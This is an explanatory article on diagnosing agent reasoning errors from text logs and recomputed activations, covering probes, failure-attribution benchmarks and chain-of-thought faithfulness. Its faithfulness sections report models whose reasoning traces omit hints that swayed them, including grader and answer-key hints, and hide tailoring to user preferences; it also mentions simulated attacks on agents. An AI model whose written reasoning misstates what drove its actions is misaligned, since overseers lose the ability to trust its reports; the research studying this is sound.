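# Diagnosing reasoning errors in language-model agents from internal activations and from text logs

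## What an agent's log records and what can be recomputed from it

A language-model agent is a program that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling a large language model. At each step the model writes some text, and the software around it carries out any action the text requests, such as a web search or a database query, and returns the result to the model as more text. Some failures come from the environment, such as a broken tool. Others are reasoning errors, in which the model overlooks a constraint or draws the wrong conclusion from a result. Diagnosing a reasoning error means finding the step at which the run went wrong and explaining why the model took it.

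An agent's log, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the stored text of its run: instructions, reasoning, actions, tool results and notes. Nearly every developer has this log. Anyone who also has the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, can examine its activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer for each small piece of text. How much activations add to a careful reading of the log has to be measured. The two kinds of evidence are less separate than they look, and a comparison that overlooks this can easily go wrong.

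### One failed run

In the invented run below, an online shop asks an agent how many orders the shop shipped in March. For each order, the shop's database holds the date the customer placed it and the date it left the warehouse.

| Point in the run | What happens | What the log stores |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The software sends the model its instructions, a description of the query tool and the question | The question and the instructions, though not always the tool description |
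| Reasoning | The model writes that it will count the orders dated in March | That sentence |
| Tool call | The model requests a count of rows whose order date falls in March | The tool's name and the query |
| Tool result | The database returns 41 | The number |
| Answer | The model answers 41; the grader expects 37 | The answer and the verdict |
| Note | The model writes that it should have used the shipping date | The note |
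| Retry | The software starts again with the note added to the instructions, and the model answers 37 | A second run, which opens with the note |

A reflection note is an agent's written explanation of its own failure, which the software gives back to the agent on later attempts.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, represent an agent's run as a sequence s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁ and so on, where s is the internal state, a is an action and o is the observation that follows. A complete log records every action and observation, but only the parts of the internal state that the model wrote down.

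Many logs are incomplete. The model's input comes partly from the task, partly from the agent software and partly from the model's provider, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) warns that reconstructing exactly what the agent received can be hard. Small details of that input matter. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes how error messages in the AgentHarm benchmark contained a file path that revealed that the task was a test, which researchers noticed only later. The log should also include the grader's rule, because a verdict of failure may be the grader's mistake. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in an airline customer-service benchmark.

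In the shop example, the log is enough to locate the error, since the model chose the wrong date before it sent the query, but it doesn't show why the model chose that date. The model may have treated "ordered" and "shipped" as the same thing, or the tool description may have included a sample query on the order date that the model copied, and the log would be the same in both cases. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) points out more generally that ordinary monitoring shows where and when an agent fails but gives little insight into why, and that a model that answers directly produces no internal transcript of how it reached its decision. A model that reasons in writing does produce a reasoning trace, but the trace is more output, and it can misdescribe what drove the action.

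### From text to activations

NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a guide for people who train agents, describes how software converts each request into the integer IDs that a language model operates on, and converts the model's output back into text. A chat template, which is a fixed pattern of markers showing where each message begins and who wrote it, turns the list of messages into a single string. A tokeniser splits the string into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each one an ID. The model takes in these IDs and generates new ones. The software then turns the new IDs back into text and parses any tool call into a structured object. A typical log keeps the messages and the parsed object but discards the IDs.

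The model uses each token's ID to look up a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a shared communication channel between the parts of the network. Most of the studies that diagnose agents from activations take their data from the residual stream.

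The updates come from attention heads and from small feed-forward networks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Each layer has many attention heads. A head compares the current token with the tokens before it, gives each a weight, and copies in information mainly from those with high weights. In a standard model, one token's vector can affect another's only through attention heads. Some heads have recognisable functions. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions induction heads, which help a model pick up patterns from its prompt, and successor heads, which map an item in an ordered series to the next. An MLP works on each token's vector separately.

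After its last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software samples one token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that most serving software does this by adding random noise to each score, in proportion to a setting called the temperature, and taking the token with the highest total. At temperature zero, it takes the token with the highest score. The software then adds the chosen token to the input, and the process repeats. In the shop example, unless the developer saved the probabilities, the log shows that the model chose "ordered" but not how close "shipped" came to being chosen.

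Storing the model's activations as well would take far more space than storing the text alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. For a 10,000-token log, that is about 1.3 billion numbers, or 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with perhaps 40 kilobytes of text.

### Recomputing the activations

Hardly anyone stores a model's activations during a run, but they can be recomputed later if the model's weights are available. The activations at each position depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that position. Randomness enters only when tokens are sampled, and the log records which tokens were chosen. A researcher can therefore feed the whole sequence, prompt and output together, back through the same model and recover the activations at every position in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues note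 that this pass often runs three to five times faster per token than the original generation, since the model can process many tokens in parallel.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) recomputed activations from logs. They ran three small models in two text environments, with 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. They then passed each logged run back through the model that had produced it and saved the residual stream at the last token of every action. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, can collect the same vectors live, but this requires some extra storage and restricts how the server processes prompts.

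The model's weights and the exact tokens determine its activations, so the activations are not an independent record of the run. They can, however, help explain how the model used the text, which the log does not show. Someone without the weights cannot obtain them. If activations predict failure better than the text does in a study, the result therefore reflects a difference between methods of analysis. A classifier extracted more from the model's processing of the text than another method extracted from the words.

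The recomputed numbers differ slightly from the originals. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles at once. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the other requests in the batch can also affect which sub-networks are used.

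Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 classifiers on the activations of three open models and compared each classifier's verdicts between pairs of runs that differed in batch size or number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved the activations by about 1%. When both runs processed the same prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. During generation, however, rounding sometimes changed which token the model chose. With bfloat16 and a new batch size, a quarter of the runs had diverged by the twentieth token. Where the tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where they still matched. Recomputing activations from recorded tokens is therefore much more reliable than generating the run again.

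Khatri, however, used inputs of only 128 tokens and generated 20 more, while agent logs run to many thousands. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that the gap between processing a text in one pass and generating it token by token can widen with output length. The serving software may also use approximations that a research copy of the model does not. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes a server that rounded some attention data to eight bits, so loading identical weights elsewhere did not reproduce the served model. With enough care, these differences can be eliminated. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates bit-for-bit agreement between two programs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. An easier safeguard is to check the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues reran the sampling rule with the original random seed at each recorded position, and it selected the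 recorded token more than 98% of the time. A much lower match rate would suggest that the researcher has the wrong weights, settings or text.

### What breaks recomputation

Outside researchers cannot recompute the activations of a closed-weight model, such as a Claude or GPT model, even from a complete log, because only the provider has the weights.

Providers of closed models also hide the reasoning. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, says that the only reasoning text developers ever receive in readable form is a summary written by a different model, and that current Claude models omit even the summary by default. The full reasoning is returned encrypted. OpenAI also withholds its models' reasoning tokens, although they take up space in the context window, the text a model can process at once. This makes diagnosis from text harder as well, because a text judge, a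 language model that diagnoses failures by reading the log, sees at most a paraphrase of the reasoning.

When a model's weights are open, the usual obstacle to recomputing its activations is that the developer saved the text but not the tokens. The same word can be split into tokens in more than one way. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of "HAVING", which a model may generate as H and AVING but which the tokeniser later splits into HAV and ING. Different programs also apply different chat templates to the same model, which changes the tokens. Tool calls are worse, because parsing a call and writing it out again can change its spacing, and some parsers repair malformed calls. The log then contains a valid call where the model wrote a broken one, which hides an error that the diagnosis should find. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the exact token IDs of the prompt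 and output, and storing them solves the problem. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* gives the rule for training that decoded tokens should never be re-encoded, and the same rule applies to diagnosis.

Activations are harder to recompute when the agent's context has been shortened. As NVIDIA points out, coding agents often summarise or cut earlier history when a run grows long, and some chat templates strip the reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI offers a compaction feature that replaces earlier turns with an encrypted item, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". After any such change, the full log no longer matches the text the model worked from. If the shop's software dropped the first attempt and kept only the note, running both attempts through the model as one text would produce activations that never occurred in the retry. Saving the token IDs of each call separately avoids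 this problem.

### The acting model and the reading model

The procedure works on any text, whether or not the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues raise this as a weakness of using activation checks to catch dishonest providers, because someone could write any text, run it through the right model, and present activations that match perfectly. For diagnosis, it means a researcher can run the log through the acting model, which produced it, or through a different model, the reading model, which only processes it afterwards.

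Ruan and colleagues used the acting model. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) instead passes each transcript once through a frozen model that only reads it, takes the residual stream at the last token of each step, and trains a linear classifier to identify the one step labeled as the failure. The two set-ups are similar but support different claims. Activations from the acting model are part of the computation that chose the action, so they can help explain why the shop agent wrote "ordered". Activations from a reading model show how much a capable model can infer from the text. A classifier may locate the failing step from them, even when the log comes from a closed model, but they cannot show that the acting model had internally represented the problem.

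If a researcher puts a new instruction such as "find the mistake" in front of the log, every later token has a different context. Even with the same weights, the model is then reading a record of its run instead of repeating the original computation. Rombaut and colleagues also give a copy of the agent's model the original input and output, and have it write reasoning that could connect them. They test this reasoning against the parts of the prompt that most influenced the output, which makes it more credible, but it is still a reconstruction.

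### Operations on activations

The simplest operation is to train a probe, a classifier (usually linear) that predicts some property from activations, such as whether the run will fail. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few features out of a large set. The hope is that each feature will match a concept people recognise, but *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such features as candidates until an experiment confirms their effect. An activation verbaliser is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) mentions several designs, some of which are trained on questions and answers about the text that the other model processed.

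Other operations change the computation, so they can test what caused an output. Suppressing attention sets chosen attention weights to zero, so that a token can no longer draw directly on some earlier passage, such as the sample query in the shop's tool description. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. One could run the shop's question with and without the sample query, then copy activations from one run into the other, layer by layer, until the model switched to the shipping date. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that the result can vary with the pair of prompts and the measure of change. Steering adds a vector to the activations during generation to push the model towards some behaviour. This produces a new run with new text, which the researcher then has to compare with the old one.

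## Where written reasoning departs from the model's computation

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. An unfaithful trace can mislead someone diagnosing an error. It may omit something that influenced the answer, give a reason that had no effect, or appear to work toward an answer the model had already computed.

Suppose the shop agent had written a long paragraph before it queried the order date. It might have copied the date from the sample query without mentioning the sample. It might have argued that accountants go by order dates, although it would have picked the same date without that argument. Or it might have compared the two dates at length when its choice was already nearly certain. The paragraph could look equally sensible in each case, so researchers use experiments to tell them apart.

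### Influences the trace omits

Researchers usually test for omissions by planting a hint in the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that favours one option, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that option. Since the hint is the only change, it probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six types of hint. According to Young (2026), whose *Lie to Me* extends their work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace doesn't show that the model has disclosed what influenced it.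 Both models are reasoning models, trained to write out extended reasoning before they answer, and such models do comparatively well on these tests. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that three reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than ordinary models such as GPT-4o.

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions from two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five types of hint that consisted of added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with almost no relation to model size. It also depended on the type of hint:

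| Hint | What it tells the model | Switches acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | This option comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

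The figures depend heavily on what the researcher counts as an acknowledgment. For those above, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9% respectively. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its figure in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgment. The experiments establish that omission is common, but they don't give any model a fixed rate of honesty that would apply to a new log.

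How often a log mentions the hint also depends on which text it keeps. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. A developer who stores only the answers, or who uses a closed model that hides its reasoning, would miss most of these mentions.

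In all these tests the hint comes with the question, whereas agents get much of their information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and added text that revealed the user's preference, for example their political leaning. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call they had already written into the transcript. They then counted how many of the answers that followed the preference had a trace in which the model stated a decision to tailor the answer.

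All 15 open-weight models stated this decision less often when the preference came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The OLMo figure exaggerates the practical problem, because that model seldom followed preferences that arrived through a tool. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of all samples in which the answer followed the preference and the trace did not record the decision:

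unstated adoption = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

This was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results, again on every model. An instruction to attribute all information to its source narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

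The same team asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect the tailoring from the transcript. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a run that adopted the preference above one that did not; guessing gives 0.5. With the reasoning trace included, the detector scored 0.71 to 0.73. Including the trace raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. Following a user's preference isn't a reasoning error, and stating a decision is a stricter standard than mentioning a hint, so these disclosure rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that the shop agent would be less likely to disclose the influence of a misleading document it had retrieved than that of a misleading remark in the question.

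An unmentioned cue can also shape the reasoning long before the model answers. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tracks how likely a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 was to give the wrong answer at each point in traces that never mentioned the misleading cue. When the cue was misleading evidence, the probability typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace. When the cue was a suggested answer, the probability reached 50% about 72% of the way through. The study had no matching traces without a cue, so some of the late rise may only reflect when the model usually settles on an answer.

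### Reasons that had no effect

A trace can mislead even when everything in it is true and relevant, if the model didn't use it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test whether a model uses a step by slightly changing the numbers in it, stopping the trace there and making the model answer. If the model was using the step, its confidence in its original answer should change.

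They run the comparison twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The second run is for steps that repeat earlier work. Such a step may look unnecessary while the original work is still there, yet be enough to produce the answer when that work is damaged. The score for a step is the average of the two effects:

score = ½ (|p₁ − p₁′| + |p₂ − p₂′|)

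Here p₁ is the probability of the original answer with the step intact, and p₁′ is the probability with the step changed. p₂ and p₂′ are the same quantities when the earlier steps are damaged. In an invented example, if changing a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 with the earlier steps intact and from 0.30 to 0.10 with them damaged, the score is ½ (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. In some of these steps, the model checked its own work. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer.

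The method probably overstates the number of useless steps. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so an early step that later steps depend on can score near zero because the model can't yet answer either way. Experiments that replace a sentence and let the model continue reasoning avoid this problem. Still, many of the low-scoring steps were dispensable. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps written by NVIDIA's Nemotron3-Super-120B preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it.

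All of this can be done without activations, by running the acting model on an edited trace and reading its probabilities. Outsiders can't do that with a closed model that hides its reasoning. Activations do give a clue to how high-scoring steps differ from low-scoring ones. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in activations between the two and added it to the activations of a step the model had been ignoring. This could make the model use the step, and sometimes correct an earlier mistake.

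### Answers settled before they are written

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to predict, partway through a trace, which option a model will choose. The first was a probe on the activations so far. The second was forced answering, which cuts the trace short and makes the same model choose immediately. For the third, they showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the partial trace and asked whether it indicated a final answer.

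On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choices of both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with high accuracy from the beginning, while the text reader matched them only later. In one case, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned over 90% probability to the eventual answer before the first word of reasoning, and its confidence did not change. The probe's confidence stayed above 90% from start to finish in 215 of 522 R1 traces on this benchmark.

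On the harder GPQA questions, the written reasoning followed the model's progress much more closely. For R1, the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement along the trace differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged somewhat even on hard questions. Expressions of doubt also reflected real uncertainty. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation about half as often per step in the traces where the probe was confident throughout.

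This is one of the clearest demonstrations that activations can contain an answer the text has not yet disclosed. However, Boppana and colleagues told the text reader to abstain unless the trace pointed to an answer, which kept it from solving the question itself. Without that restriction, a capable model could probably guess R1's answer to an easy recall question from the question alone. The gap between the activation and text results therefore measures how much the trace disclosed, which is less than a determined reader could infer. Forced answering also revealed the early commitment without a probe, although it requires access to the acting model.

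Knowing whether an intermediate answer is right helps diagnose errors. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that probes can read this from a reasoning model's activations, with well-calibrated confidence. The models use this information poorly, often continuing with unnecessary checks after reaching a correct answer.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) applied the idea to agents in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. They collected 22,714 runs in which two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, worked on 1,231 programming tasks from real software projects. After every edit, they recorded whether the code parsed, whether it passed all the tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start and whether it had broken anything that worked before. They trained linear probes to predict these results from the residual stream while the agent was writing.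 The best probe for predicting whether the code would pass all its tests reached an AUROC of 0.83.

Further probes predicted the state of the code a given number of steps later. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUROC for full correctness fell as follows on the two benchmarks:

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.77 | about 0.82 |
| 25 | about 0.55 | about 0.65 |
| 50 | about 0.52 | about 0.60 |

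Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent programs they have not yet written, up to roughly 25 steps ahead, and call this distance the latent programming horizon. At that distance the signal is weak, and it has simpler explanations. The recorded state of the code changes only when the agent edits it, and the median run contained just two edits, so the program 25 steps later may be the one that already exists. The probe may also be detecting the difficulty of the task, since an agent given a task that is too hard for it tends to have broken code throughout. Control probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, which rules out a probe that merely fits noise. Showing that the activations held information missing from the log would require comparing the probes with a classifier that reads the log. The researchers also do not claim that the agents used this information.

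Predicting what a program will do many steps ahead is harder than detecting an error that is about to happen. In the web-agent case discussed later, a probe fires before the agent has produced any output.

### Reasoning without text

Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning entirely in activations. The 3.5-billion-parameter model Huginn-0125 passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so its output layers can convert the state after any repetition into the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

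Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, used this to track the model's answers to 260 multiple-choice questions over 30 repetitions, with the options in 25 different orders. They counted a switch whenever one option led for at least three repetitions in a row but a different option later became the final answer. This happened in 32% of instances. For example, on a question about how to classify a starfish, the leading option changed from "fish" to "echinoderm". In 72% of the switches, the dropped option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. The final answer was correct in 52% of the switches.

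A log of these runs would contain only the question and the final choice. When the model was wrong, a reader could not tell whether the wrong option had ranked first throughout or had replaced another. This is a small model on a synthetic test, and its training makes its intermediate states unusually easy to read. But if developers adopt such designs for agents, logs will lose most of their value for explaining errors, and people without access to the weights will have no substitute.

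### Whether the text or the activations carry the reasoning

Some researchers conclude from these results that reasoning happens mainly inside the model and that the trace is a partial report of it. Wang (2026) argues this in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, citing evidence that traces often omit what influenced the answer and that activations can reveal an answer or its correctness before the text does. Wang also cites work that improved models' reasoning by changing activations, without asking for written steps. Written steps clearly improve performance, but Wang notes that part of the benefit may come from the extra computation that goes with them. In a 2024 experiment by Pfau and colleagues, replacing the written steps with meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the gain on some tasks.

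The main objection comes from the model's structure. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only upwards through them, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. Suppose the shop agent must calculate its stock after 200 sales and deliveries, with an automatic reorder whenever stock falls below 20. Each balance depends on the one before, and the chain soon becomes too long for a single pass through the layers. The model has to write down intermediate balances and work from them, so a wrong balance in the text will cause a wrong answer.

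Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They used only traces in which the written reasoning had greatly raised the model's confidence in its answer. In each trace, they found the sentence where forced answering showed the largest jump in confidence, which they called the commitment boundary. They then changed numbers on either side of this boundary in traces from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same OpenAI family, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

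| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, edits before the boundary | Answer unchanged, edits after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary, where the model settled on its answer, was a cause of that answer. The text after it mattered much less, though heavy changes there still altered 28% of the answers. The comparison is a little uneven, because the researchers cut the trace off at the boundary when they changed the earlier numbers but kept all the earlier text when they changed the later ones. The later text was often a large share of the trace. Google's Gemma-4-26B typically settled on its answer after 13–23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

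Text that the model needs is also more likely to be informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues, among others, in which traces tended to be faithful when the model depended on them to perform well. It also cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues to treat the trace as part of the model's working state, stored outside the model, rather than as a message to a reader. On that view, the two sets of findings conflict little. The shop agent must write down its stock balances to get the right total, but it doesn't need to write down why it took the reorder level to be 20.

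Wang also compared three approaches using equal amounts of computation: working through written steps, intervening on activations, and spending more computation on search or repeated sampling. Intervening on activations did best on a set of school mathematics problems, by 1.9 percentage points over the runner-up. Written steps did best by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering task set up so that success depended on a written plan for retrieving documents. Extra search or sampling did best by 3.4 points on MATH, and no approach clearly led on a programming benchmark. In a more direct test, corrupting the text did less harm than disrupting the relevant activations on the school problems, but more harm on HotpotQA. The margins are small, and Wang presents internal reasoning as a default assumption that depends on the task.

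Agents often resemble the HotpotQA case because what they write determines what they read next. Once the shop agent has put the order date in its query, the database will return 41 regardless of what else was in the agent's activations. The queries and tool results in an agent's log are therefore stronger evidence of how the run unfolded than the reasoning around them. A researcher can also change the queries and results and run the agent again.

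## Finding the failing step in the log and testing it by replay

To change a query and run the agent again, a researcher has to know which query to change. The usual target is the failing step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. The definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who call an error of this kind decisive. They write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. For a mistaken step t, they imagine a second run, τ′, which is identical before t, has a correct action at t, and then adjusts the later actions to fit. The error at t is decisive if

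Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

and the failing step is the earliest step with a decisive error. In the shop example, that is the query on the order date. Changing the final answer from 41 to 37 would also produce a success, which is why the definition asks for the earliest such step. If the agent had also mistyped a column name and fixed it after an error message, that would be a mistake but not the failing step.

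*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the failing step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second, fact-checking agent overlooks it, the failing step is the checker's oversight, because the run could still have recovered until then. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the failing step would be the invention.

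Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents on research questions that require browsing the web and reading files. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, but 58 of the runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and marking the failing steps, based on what they thought a correction would achieve. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those cases by discussion.

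### How text judges search a log

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways for a text judge to find the failing step. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and names a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake, without knowing whether the agents later repaired it. In the halving method, it picks the half of the log that it thinks contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. A log of 64 steps takes six rounds, and if the judge picks the wrong half in any round, it can no longer find the right step.

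All three methods have trouble with errors that look harmless when they happen. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a Who&When run in which a browsing agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its attempts to recover in the following steps also go wrong. Those attempts look worse than the click, so a judge that rates each step separately tends to choose one of them as the error.

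Newer methods therefore trace how information passes between steps. DeFA (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, *Defa*, 2026) first links each tool request to its result and each delegated task to its execution. A model then adds a link wherever a later step uses information from an earlier one, such as a retrieved value in a calculation. Next, it lists the steps that may have violated a task requirement, traces where their information came from, and checks whether later steps adopted or corrected the result. A final model call compares the listed steps and picks one as the failing step.

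In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, and an assistant compared the rankings at step 16. The answer given at step 19 was five, but the correct answer was six. The assistant had left out *Demon Slayer*, which the table listed in tenth place, and counted the film just below it instead. DeFA identified step 16 as the failing step, as the human annotators had.

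In *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model writes down how the task ought to go before the judge sees any intermediate step, so that the judge is less likely to adopt the agent's own wrong assumption. FALAT then labels the links between suspicious steps. If a step is wrong only because it builds on an earlier corrupted result, FALAT moves the blame back to the source. It usually drops a step from the search if no later step used its output. For up to three remaining candidates, the model considers whether a correction would have recovered the right answer, using only the log and without running the agent.

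The table shows how often each method named the exact step that was labelled. The GPT-4o figures are from Zhang and colleagues, who gave the judge the correct answer to the task. The GLM-5.2 figures are from Deng and colleagues. ErrorProbe, the strongest competitor to their method on Who&When with GLM-5.2, works backwards from visible symptoms and uses specialised agents to check each hypothesis.

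| Method | GPT-4o, algorithm-built teams | GPT-4o, Magentic-One | GLM-5.2, all of Who&When | GLM-5.2, Who&When Pro (300 text runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% | – | – |
| All at once | 12.5% | 5.3% | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| Halving | 24.0% | 6.9% | 31.5% | 64.3% |
| ErrorProbe | – | – | 43.5% | 70.3% |
| DeFA | – | – | 52.7% | 80.3% |

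FALAT reached 46.0% on the algorithm-built teams and 29.1% on Magentic-One, but it used different models from DeFA, so the scores don't show which method is better. Who&When Pro uses errors that researchers inserted, so the location of each one is known. Inserted errors seem easier to find, and judges can also guess some benchmark labels from surface cues, which the section on probes discusses.

On Who&When, the search method greatly affects exact accuracy but matters much less when an approximate location is enough. With GLM-5.2, reading the whole log at once came within three steps of the labeled step in 68.5% of runs, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. Three steps is a generous margin for the algorithm-built teams' logs, which have at most ten steps. On the longest Magentic-One logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the exact accuracy of all three original methods fell to nearly zero.

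### What the full record adds

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but omit the prompts and messages they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, one of them a single agent that fixes software bugs. Each record includes the complete input to every model call, along with the agents' configuration and the design of the system. A judge that could look things up in the record received different amounts of it:

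| What the judge could use | Failing step correct |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 17% |
| Outputs and system information | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 23% |
| Full record | 30% |
| Full record, with replay of suspected steps | 33% |

The full record improved accuracy by 76% in relative terms, and most of that improvement required the inputs. Without them, the judge can't tell whether an agent ignored a piece of information or never received it. Even with the full record, the judge often missed early errors. In the Magentic-One runs, it found 52% of the failing steps in the last third of the log but only 8% of those in the first third.

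Replay added little here, but the test was limited. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp's (2026) review of such methods, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, the software changed the input to the suspected step and checked only the next three steps, without letting the run finish to see whether the agent would succeed.

### Why a label can't establish a cause

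All these accuracies measure agreement with labels that people assigned by reading the logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such labels can't show whether a step caused the failure or merely accompanied it. An agent that skips a check in a failed run may also skip it in a successful one. They cite the observation, from a well-known catalogue of multi-agent failures, that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs".

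They ran into the same problem in their own analysis of a collection of simulated attacks on agents. The harmful content reached the agent through a service's response in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the tasks analysed, so the first figure does not by itself show that agents trust such responses too much. After they adjusted for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is consistent with no difference.

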